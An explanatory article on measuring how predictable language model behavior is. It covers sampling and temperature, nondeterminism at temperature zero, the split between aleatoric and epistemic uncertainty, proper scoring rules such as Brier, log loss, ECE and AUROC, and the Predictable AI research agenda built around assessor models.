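# Measuring how predictable a language model's behavior is: metrics and assessor models

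## What there is to predict about a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It estimates what is likely to come next in a passage, and by repeating that step it writes answers, code or commands to other software. Developers train it on very large collections of text and then train it further to follow instructions. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as a set of rules, so people who depend on a model have to measure how well they can predict what it will do.

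Researchers have tried to predict a language model's behavior in several ways. Some ask the model the same question many times and compare its answers. Others train a second model to guess where the first will fail, or search the first model's internal state for early signs of its answer. The *target model* is the model whose behavior is being predicted, and a *predictor* is any person, program or model that forecasts something about it. The difficulty of a forecast depends on what it is about and what information the predictor has access to, and both vary a great deal between studies that all use the word "predictability".

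### From prompt to text

Language models process and generate text as tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives its length as about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

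*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the arithmetic for a customer-support agent facing a refund request. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as an order database or a payment system, in a loop of acting and reading the results. The example reduces the vocabulary to four candidates with invented scores: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case to a human (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0), and deny the request (−1.0). Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

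Something then has to pick a token. Under *sampling*, the software draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so this agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request outright in about two. A setting named *temperature* changes the odds before the draw. If *z* stands for a token's score and *T* for the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

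where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The formula is undefined at zero, so software usually treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. After each token is chosen, the software adds it to the prompt and the model scores the vocabulary again, so a single early draw can change everything after it. In an agent, it can also change a tool call, which then returns different information that becomes part of the next prompt.

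### Why runs differ even at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different texts even under greedy decoding, which removes the random draw and should in theory make the output identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to a large version of Qwen3, an openly available Chinese model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City".

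The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Commercial servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't know. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a last-digit difference is enough to swap their ranking. When engineers at Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all thousand texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with these routines.

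This does happen, but how often is less clear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a small Qwen3 model, both alone and in four kinds of batch, and only the output from the batch of eight diverged, at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a broader test, with twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Greedy results varied across these combinations, more so for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Storing numbers at higher precision nearly eliminated the variation.

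The differences can go beyond wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one set of test questions changed by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They found that agents able to solve a task often failed on some of the five runs.

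Many current models don't let users set the temperature to zero. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone predicting those models' behavior has to account for the random draw as well as the rounding.

### Text, meaning, correctness and action

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund because a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's agent reads the message, checks the order and replies. A predictor might try to forecast at least four things here.

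The exact text of the reply is the hardest target to predict. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just twenty tokens. Meaning is a looser target, since "We have refunded your kettle" and "Your money is on its way back" share almost no words but tell the customer the same thing. Correctness needs a standard outside the model, because the decision has to agree with the shop's refund policy and the facts of the order. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the forecasting of AI outcomes as a research field, uses the term *validity indicator* for a measurable outcome such as correctness or safety. It argues that these are often more sensible to predict than the full output, since people frequently use generative models because they want something they could not have written in advance. The last target is the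 agent's action. The agent can refund, refuse, escalate or ask a question, and a predictor may only need to forecast which of the four it will do.

A model can be predictable in one of these senses and unpredictable in another. The Feynman texts are a mild case, since the first difference between them, Queens or New York City, barely changes the meaning. A clearer case is an agent that grants every refund request. Its action is perfectly predictable, but predicting whether a particular refund will be correct requires knowing whether the customer was entitled to it. Conversely, suppose the shop's policy sends every large claim to a human, but the agent never escalates and instead grants half of the large claims at random and refuses the rest. A predictor can be certain that each of these decisions will be wrong, but has only a 50% chance of predicting whether the agent will grant or refuse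 the claim.

Similar text can also lead to different actions. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, two similar database queries return different sets of customers because one asks for those whose status is "active" and the other for those whose status is "active" or "pending". Consistency also depends on the level of detail at which actions are compared. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeated the same kinds of action from run to run much more reliably than they repeated the order of those actions.

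### What the predictor knows, and when

The predictor has at least the prompt, which in the shop would include the customer's message and the agent's instructions. It may also have the target's past results, such as a record of a thousand earlier requests that marks which decisions turned out to be wrong. A predictor trained on such a record to estimate the chance of success on a new task is called an *assessor*. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that predictors can also use facts the target never receives, such as how complex the task is or whether more powerful systems failed at it.

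Someone with access to the model's internals can read its *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing the prompt. In the standard design that Hydari and Iqbal describe, the model calculates the scores for the next token from the activations at the last position of the prompt, using a multiplication and an addition. So someone who has those activations and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) can calculate the next token's probabilities exactly. The activations are much weaker evidence about a decision three hundred tokens later, because each token in between may be randomly sampled.

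With a reasoning model, a predictor could also read the first half of the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its answer, and forecast the rest. This depends on whether the company that runs the model makes the trace available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the interface for Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves out the text of the trace unless the user requests a summarized display.

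The predictor can also run the target many times on the same prompt and count how often each outcome occurs. If the agent issues a refund in fourteen of twenty trial runs, the estimated probability of a refund is around 70 percent. This only works if the trials match the conditions of the run being predicted. If the agent consults a live database, for example, someone has to freeze the database first so that every run uses the same data.

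Any of these predictions can be made at different times. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates *anticipative* predictors, which work before the target runs, from *reactive* ones, which examine its output before anyone acts on it. An anticipative predictor would let the shop send the kettle complaint to a human before the agent saw it, while a reactive one would check the agent's finished decision before any money moved. Forecasting is easier with the output available, particularly for safety, but by then the shop has paid for the run. Predicting from a half-finished reasoning trace falls between the two. Predicting from repeated samples is harder to classify, because the samples come before the run that matters but still require the target to run many times. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, a predictor fixes part of an agent's payoff before the agent chooses,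 so a forecast based on the finished answer would come too late.

### Chance and ignorance

A predictor with good information can still be wrong. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the forecaster doesn't know. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty limits any predictor's score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which no amount of training data will let anyone predict with more than 50 percent accuracy. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads seven times in ten, and so always bets on heads, will still lose about three bets in ten.

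The two parts can be given numbers. Let *Y* be 1 if the agent refunds the kettle and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be its probability of refunding. The law of total variance, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies to uncertainty over a model's parameters, works equally well for a predictor's uncertainty over *p*:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If a predictor has never seen this agent handle a damaged item and thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the epistemic term is 0.16 and the aleatoric term is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Twenty trial runs would almost certainly reveal which value is right, which would remove the epistemic term but leave the aleatoric term at 0.09. If the predictor already knows that an agent refunds exactly half the time, the total is also 0.25, but all of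 it is aleatoric, so trial runs would not reduce it.

Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on what the predictor knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which is no longer purely a matter of chance for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. Sampling from a language model is similar, because the software's "random" numbers come from an algorithm whose whole sequence follows from a starting number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, which should sample identical text when started from the same seed. A predictor with the seed, the weights and matching hardware conditions could therefore replay the draw. A customer of a commercial service has none of these, and the size of the batch depends on what other customers are sending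 at that moment, so the draw is effectively random to them.

Most papers on language models use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" to describe the target model's own uncertainty about an answer. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), the uncertainty is epistemic when a model lacks the answer and spreads its probability over many candidates, and aleatoric when the model has the answer but the question allows several phrasings. The labels can switch for someone predicting the model's behavior. If the shop's agent has no information about the refund limit and spreads its probability evenly over three amounts, its uncertainty is epistemic, because more information would remove it. A predictor who knows about that even spread still can't tell which amount the agent will give, so the predictor's uncertainty is aleatoric. An agent that gives the same wrong limit every time is entirely predictable, even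 though it lacks the right answer.

### The base rate

A predictor can use the *base rate*, the overall frequency of an outcome, without looking at individual cases. If the agent grants 80 percent of requests, a forecast of "80 percent" for every customer will be right on average but won't help identify which customers will be refused. Rabanser and colleagues observe that average accuracy has the same weakness, because an agent that fails on identifiable tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random.

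*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an expected performance of 62.5 percent. One car's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a single measurement is enough to predict either well. Predicting the results of two more cars requires both measurements. For the remaining two, a predictor limited to simple formulas based on bends and fog can do little better than repeat the average.

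Extreme base rates make forecasting trivially easy. An agent that is always wrong is as predictable as one that is always right, because a constant forecast predicts either one perfectly. So a predictor that is correct 99 percent of the time about an agent that grants 99 percent of requests may have learned only that the agent nearly always grants them.

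## How to score a predictor

Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that the shop's agent will grant each of ten refund requests. It gives four of them a 90 percent chance, two a 60 percent chance and four a 20 percent chance. The agent then grants five of the ten:

| Forecast | Requests | Refunded | Share refunded | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.62 |
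| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 2.28 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 6.32 |

Studies of language models mostly use five measures to grade forecasts like these, and a predictor can do well on one and badly on another. In the formulas below, *r* is the forecast probability of a refund, *y* is 1 if the agent refunds and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is the number of requests.

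### Five measures

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the outcome the predictor thought most likely is the one that happens:

accuracy = (cases where the most likely outcome happened) / N.

Here the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 count as "refund" and the forecasts of 0.2 as "no refund", so the predictor is right seven times out of ten. Accuracy doesn't reflect how confident each forecast was, and it can be high just because the base rate is extreme.

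The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (r − y)².

A lower score is better, and the ten forecasts score 0.212. The measure comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950) applied it to rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives values twice the modern ones. On that scale, ten forecasts in the paper scored 0.19, while always forecasting the actual frequency of rain, 30 percent, would have scored 0.42.

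The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, uses only the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)].

The ten forecasts have a log loss of 0.632 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With more than two outcomes, forecasts that gave the actual outcome the same probability have the same log loss but can have different Brier scores. Suppose two predictors both put 60 percent on a refund, and the agent refunds. The first put the other 40 percent on escalation, and the second spread it evenly over the three remaining actions. Both have a log loss of 0.51, but in Brier's original version the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.21.

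*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares forecasts with observed frequencies. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average forecast in the bin − share of cases in the bin where y = 1|,

where *n* is the number of cases in a bin. The three groups in the table have gaps of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, for an ECE of 0.10.

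*AUROC* measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens. It takes every pair made of one refunded and one refused request, and counts how often the refunded one had the higher forecast, with ties worth half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Five refunds and five refusals make 25 pairs. The predictor earns 18.5 points on them, so its AUROC is 0.74.

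Two more predictors make the differences between the measures easier to see. One makes the probabilities more extreme, turning every 0.9 into 0.99 and every 0.2 into 0.01. The other predicts 0.5 every time.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.70 | 0.212 | 0.632 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Exaggerated forecasts | 0.70 | 0.248 | 1.070 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
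| 50 percent every time | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |

The exaggerated forecasts have the same accuracy and AUROC as the originals. The constant forecast has the lowest calibration error of the three, although it contains no information about which customers will get their money back.

### Rules that reward honesty

In his paper, Brier complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. A *proper* scoring rule removes this incentive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

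The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. If a predictor believes the chance of a refund is *p* but reports *r*, its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report r, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p, so only an honest report gets the lowest expected score.

Squaring the errors matters because absolute errors reward overconfidence. A predictor whose estimate is 70 percent has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it reports 70 percent, but only 0.30 if it reports 100 percent. Gneiting and Raftery warn about the closely related linear score, which rewards a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome and is intuitive but improper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since a predictor whose estimate is 70 percent can report 51 or 99 percent and expect to be right just as often.

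The log score is also strictly proper. A predictor that believes p but reports r adds p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) to its expected loss, which is never negative and is zero only when r = p. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a predictor gives a refund a 1 percent chance and the refund happens, its Brier score for that case is 0.98 and its log loss is 4.6. If it had given a 0.1 percent chance, the Brier score would rise only to 0.998, while the log loss would rise to 6.9. A forecast of zero for something that happens makes the log loss infinite, however good the other forecasts were. In the table above, two confident mistakes make the exaggerated forecasts worse than the constant 50 percent forecast on log loss, though they remain slightly better on the Brier score.

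The right penalty depends on how the forecast will be used. Suppose a human check costs the shop $5 and prevents a wrong refund that would cost $100. The shop should pay for a check whenever the chance of a wrong refund is above 5 percent. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every such decision problem produces a proper scoring rule, with the loss from acting on the forecast as the penalty. Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score for yes-or-no events combines the losses at different decision thresholds, giving each threshold a weight. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1 percent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 percent. The log score therefore suits a user who needs to distinguish a 1 percent chance of failure from a 0.1 percent chance, but it puts too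 much weight on extreme thresholds for someone whose own threshold is near 50 percent.

All strictly proper rules have the same ideal forecast, but training on different rules can produce different predictors. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using five different proper rules as the reward. The Brier-trained version had the best Brier score (0.1648) and AUROC (0.751), while the log-trained version had the best log score and the lowest ECE. Their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005, and the main comparison used one training run per rule, so the Brier ranking could easily change. The difference in ECE was larger, at 0.043 against 0.057. They also limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the log penalty milder than in the textbook rule by capping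 it at about 6.9.

### Why calibration error and AUROC are not proper

The constant forecast in the table has a calibration error of zero because the forecast is always 50% and five of the ten cases in its single bin are refunds. This is a general problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases ECE or the other calibration measures then in use. ECE can't increase because forecasts that are too high in one bin and too low in another both add to the error, but they offset each other when all the cases share one bin.

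In the paper's example, the true chances vary from case to case, anywhere between one third and two thirds. A predictor who always reports 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate. A predictor who reports each true chance exactly has an ECE of at least one third. Almost no two of these exact forecasts are equal, so each case gets its own bin, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce this penalty, but they don't make ECE a proper score.

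A predictor that forecasts cases one at a time, and sees each result before the next forecast, can also improve its calibration score by misreporting later forecasts. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 requests a 50 percent chance of a refund, and the agent happens to refund 55 of them. If the predictor is certain that the agent will refuse the next ten, it can still report 50 percent for each. The 50 percent bin then holds 55 refunds in 110 cases, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though the predictor knew that ten of its forecasts were false. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) analyzes this strategy and proves that no measure can completely rule out such gains in this sequential setting while still separating calibrated predictors from miscalibrated ones.

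If all the forecasts are made before any results are known, a calibration measure can be proper, meaning that honest probabilities minimize its expected value. Hartline and colleagues pick a random cut-off between 0 and 1, add up the errors of the forecasts below it and of those above it, square the two totals, and average over all cut-offs. For forecasts with more than two outcomes, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) warns that measures that aren't proper can favor a less informative predictor simply because it reports coarser probabilities. Even a proper calibration measure must approach zero for any calibrated predictor as the sample grows. This includes a predictor that reports only the true base rate, so low calibration error is never evidence that a predictor can tell one case from another.

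AUROC has the opposite gap. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a predictor could halve all its probabilities without changing its score. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) uses four linked outcomes to show that AUROC isn't always proper for rankings either. In the shop example, suppose the agent has a 1/2 chance of refunding only the first two of four customers, a 7/16 chance of refunding only the third, and a 1/16 chance of refunding only the fourth. Ranking the customers by their true probability of a refund puts the first two on top, at 1/2 each, and gives an expected AUROC of 31/48. Moving the third customer to the top raises it to 33/48. When only the third customer gets a refund, the entire score depends on that customer's rank, so the move gains more in that scenario than it loses in the first.

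Byrne calls the example contrived, and proves that honest ranking is optimal if the outcomes are independent or if the predictor knows in advance how many will be positive. Separate runs of a language model are close to independent for someone who knows the model's exact probabilities. But the outcomes are linked for a predictor who is unsure whether the shop has just tightened its refund policy, because the policy affects every customer. A more common problem is that when a test includes several runs of each task, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by ranking easy tasks above hard ones.

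### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score covers both calibration and discrimination, and simple arithmetic separates them. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the split as

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For a yes-or-no outcome, let *r* be the forecast in each group of cases that share a forecast, *o* the observed frequency in that group, and *q* the overall base rate. The parts are then

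miscalibration = Σ (n/N)(r − o)²,

discrimination = Σ (n/N)(o − q)²,

uncertainty = q(1 − q).

The original ten forecasts have a miscalibration of 0.012, a discrimination of 0.050 and an uncertainty of 0.250, so their score is 0.012 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.212. Exaggerating the forecasts raises the miscalibration to 0.048 and leaves the other two parts unchanged. The constant forecast has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.250.

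Miscalibration is usually the easier fault to fix. Foster and Hart combine the last two parts into a single quantity, *refinement*, the lowest score anyone could reach by relabeling the same groups. Replacing 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with the observed frequencies of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 would lower the Brier score to 0.20, and the exaggerated forecasts would get the same score after correction. Someone with enough past results can estimate these corrections before the next batch of forecasts. Relabeling can't help the predictor that says 50 percent every time, because all its cases are in one group.

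A careless correction can also destroy information. Resin re-examined a method that an earlier study had recommended because it gave image classifiers very low calibration error. Across seven classifiers on a standard ten-class image set, the method cut average miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009, on a scale multiplied by 100. But it also more than doubled the average Brier score, from 0.78 to 1.83, and lowered average accuracy from 95 to 89 percent, harm that calibration error alone did not reveal. Resin got better results from isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the forecast rises and so mostly preserves the order of the cases. Smoothing the curve and making the class probabilities add up to one gave the best overall Brier score.

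### Comparing predictors of different models

The uncertainty term makes raw Brier scores misleading across target models. A predictor who reports the base rate *q* for every case scores q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. Gneiting and Raftery give the general warning that scores from different sets of cases mix the quality of the forecaster with how predictable the cases were. Meteorologists deal with this by using a *skill score*, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. For the Brier score with the base rate as reference, it is

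skill = 1 − Brier / (q(1 − q)).

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, a constant forecast of the base rate has a skill of 0, and anything worse than that forecast has negative skill. An assessor with a Brier score of 0.20 on a model that is 50 percent accurate has more skill than one with a better Brier score, 0.085, on a model that is 90 percent accurate. The first has a skill of 1 − 0.20/0.25, or 0.20, and the second has a skill of 1 − 0.085/0.09, or about 0.06. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5 percent of questions resolved to yes, so a constant forecast of that rate would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The Brier-trained model's score of 0.165 therefore gives a skill of about 0.19, and the untrained model's 0.186 gives about 0.09.

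Skill scores have a flaw of their own. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the outcomes generally makes a proper rule improper, though Gneiting and Raftery report that for the Brier skill score the gains from hedging become negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Robert Winkler proposed an alternative in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) and tried it on rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors of language models, apply it to the forecasting of correct answers. With *c* as the target model's average accuracy, it is

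Winkler's score = (1/N) Σ [(c − y)² − (r − y)²] / d,

where *d* is c² if the forecast is at or below *c*, and (1 − c)² if it is above. The numerator is the improvement over reporting *c*, and the denominator rescales it so that a perfect forecast earns 1 whether the model succeeds or fails. Always reporting *c* earns 0.

The rule is proper if *c* is fixed in advance. A predictor who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a score of [(c − p)² − (r − p)²]/d for that case, which is largest at r = p. At c = 0.5 the two denominators are equal and the score equals Brier skill, so the ten refund forecasts score 0.152 on both. For very accurate models, the rule treats the two directions differently. With c = 0.9, a forecast of 99 percent scores 0.99 if the model succeeds and −17 if it fails. A few such failures can determine the average, so results on small test sets are unstable.

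AUROC needs no rescaling, since 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect at any base rate. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that AUROC for a single class stays the same when the class becomes rarer, as long as the forecasts within each class keep the same distribution, while the Brier score generally changes. Neither AUROC nor a skill score measures how good the target model is, so Pacchiardi and colleagues mainly rank models and assessors together, by the accuracy that remains after the assessor rejects risky cases.

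### The best possible score

The limit that chance sets on a predictor's score can be calculated for each rule. Suppose a predictor sees the prompt and knows the exact probability of every outcome, but has no access to the random draw. Its best expected score follows from the definition of each rule. For accuracy, it should name the most likely outcome, which happens with probability max *p*. The log and Brier scores are strictly proper, so it should report the true probabilities, and its expected loss is what remains when r = p. Averaged over prompts, which E stands for, the limits are

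accuracy: E[max p],

log loss: E[H], where H = −Σ p ln p,

Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome: E[p(1 − p)].

H is the *entropy* of the outcome, which measures how spread out its probabilities are and is zero when one outcome is certain. Gneiting and Raftery call the best achievable expected score under a proper rule a "generalized entropy". For the log score, this is Shannon's entropy.

If the agent grants a certain refund request with probability 0.7, a predictor that can't see the random draw can expect at best 70 percent accuracy, a Brier score of 0.21 and a log loss of 0.61 nats. The *agreement rate*, the probability that two runs give the same result, is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A predictor that runs the agent once and forecasts the same result for the next run will therefore be right 58 percent of the time. One that runs it often enough to learn that a refund is the more likely result,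 and then always forecasts a refund, will be right 70 percent of the time.

The limits also depend on how the probabilities vary between prompts. Each of the agents below grants 70 percent of requests overall:

| Chance of a refund | Best accuracy | Agreement | Best Brier | Best log loss | Highest Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every request | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.95 for half, 0.45 for half | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
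| 1 for 70 percent, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the law of total variance, q(1 − q) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]. A better predictor can remove only Var(p), so the highest possible skill is Var(p)/(q(1 − q)). For the first agent this is zero, even for a predictor that knows everything about the agent except the draw. AUROC is also limited, and a fully informed predictor of the second agent would reach only about 0.80.

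A low skill score can therefore mean that the predictor is poor or that the target model is close to random on those prompts. Repeated runs can show which. For a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p) is half the probability that two runs disagree, so half the average disagreement over a set of prompts is the lowest Brier score a predictor can expect without access to the random draw. Suppose an assessor scores 0.21. If runs disagree 42 percent of the time, the limit is also 0.21, and no assessor without the draw can expect to do better. If they disagree 10 percent of the time, the limit is 0.05, and most of the assessor's error comes from inaccurate estimates of the model's probabilities.

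## The Predictable AI research agenda

The scores used to grade predictors can also grade the AI system being predicted. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a research agenda on this idea in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its central claim is that developers should put predictability ahead of average performance, their usual goal, so that people can tell in advance when a system will work.

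According to the paper, engineers have no complete specification to verify general-purpose systems such as language models against, and nobody expects these systems to succeed at every request. A user therefore learns little from a benchmark average about whether the system will handle the request at hand. The paper adds that predictability matters legally because liability for damage depends on whether the risk was foreseeable.

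The six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an expected performance of 62.5 percent, illustrate the claim. A passenger can make good use of the car that struggles only on winding roads by taking it on straight ones. With the cars whose failures follow no visible pattern, the passenger can't tell before a trip whether the car will fail. The paper concludes that the more predictable car is preferable "all else being equal". This is a weaker claim than putting predictability ahead of performance, because the six cars perform equally well by design.

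### Unpredictability as the lowest reachable loss

The agenda defines a system's *unpredictability*, Q, relative to a family of predictors. For requests that don't depend on one another, the definition is

Q = min E[S(f(x), v)], taken over all predictors f in F(b).

Here *x* is the information the predictor has about the task, the system and the user, and *v* is the validity indicator, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. *S* is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. F(b) is the family of predictors that someone could build within a budget *b* of data, computing power or parameters. Q is the expected loss of the best predictor in that family. The general version also gives the predictor earlier cases and lets it forecast some distance into the future.

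Suppose each car trip either succeeds or fails. If the family of predictors contains only constant forecasts, all six cars have the same unpredictability Q, which is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23 on the Brier score. Adding simple predictors that use information about bends and fog lowers Q for four of the cars. Q stays near 0.23 for the other two unless a richer family includes a predictor that captures a pattern in their failures.

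The paper's real data from the Animal AI Olympics, a competition for AI agents, show the same effect. Burnell and colleagues predicted which navigation tasks each agent would complete. Forecasting the overall success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate lowered it to 0.176. A model that also used the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154. The agents' results were the same throughout, so all the improvement came from the predictors.

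Predictability therefore depends on both the system and whoever is trying to predict it. In an experiment, the expected loss of one trained predictor is only an upper limit on Q, because another predictor in the same family might do better. Irreducible randomness sets a lower limit on Q.

A system that always fails has a Q of zero, so minimizing Q alone could select a useless system. The paper's goal is therefore a good trade-off between Q and performance. In the Animal AI data, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the paper suggests that Juohmaru could be preferable. The choice between them depends on how harmful failures are, so it can't be made from the formula alone.

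### The validity envelope

A system that fails often can still be useful if its operators know when not to use it. The agenda calls the conditions in which a system predictably works its *validity envelope*. Formally, this is the largest set of cases in which average validity is at least ω and the predictor's loss is at most σ. For the car that struggles on bends, the envelope would be mostly trips on fairly straight roads.

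Because ω is a threshold on average success, setting it at 90 percent could let the largest qualifying set include one trip that is certain to crash for every nine that are certain to succeed. The predictor could foresee every crash, and so have zero loss, and the set would still qualify. A safety rule needs a threshold for each trip. The paper offers this as an alternative, accepting a case only if its predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold τ. In its example, an assessor for GPT-3 models reformatting data rejected requests with less than a 1 percent predicted chance of success, which avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost 1.5 percent of the correct answers.

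The envelope covers the output's validity, not its content. The paper calls the system's own task the *base problem* and predicting the validity of its output the *alt problem*. A marketing speech, for example, can be surprising and still predictably inoffensive. In interviews reported in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), some users similarly associated slight unpredictability with a more powerful system. The formula accepts any measurable outcome, so *v* could also be an agent's choice between two options, but an assessor trained only on correctness would not predict that choice.

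The agenda classifies prediction problems along several dimensions. Besides the predictor's inputs and whether it works before or after the system runs, these include:

- *Granularity*: a forecast can concern one request or a whole benchmark, and one user or many.
- *Horizon*: the outcome may arrive within seconds, like a chatbot's answer, or after months, like the hours that a coding assistant saves a company.
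- *Hypotheticality*: the system may not exist yet. Developers use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average error to its size, data and computing power, to forecast a model before they train it.

A forecast that is good for one setting of these dimensions may be useless for another. For example, a scaling law can closely predict a future model's average error without identifying any question the model will get wrong.

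### Who makes the forecast

The agenda considers three kinds of predictor: people, the system itself and a separate model. A system's own confidence is convenient, but obtaining it usually means running the system, and it is based only on the system's own training data. Training a system to forecast its success could also conflict with training it to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. The agenda develops the third option furthest, which is to train a separate model, called an assessor, on past results. An assessor can make predictions without running the system.

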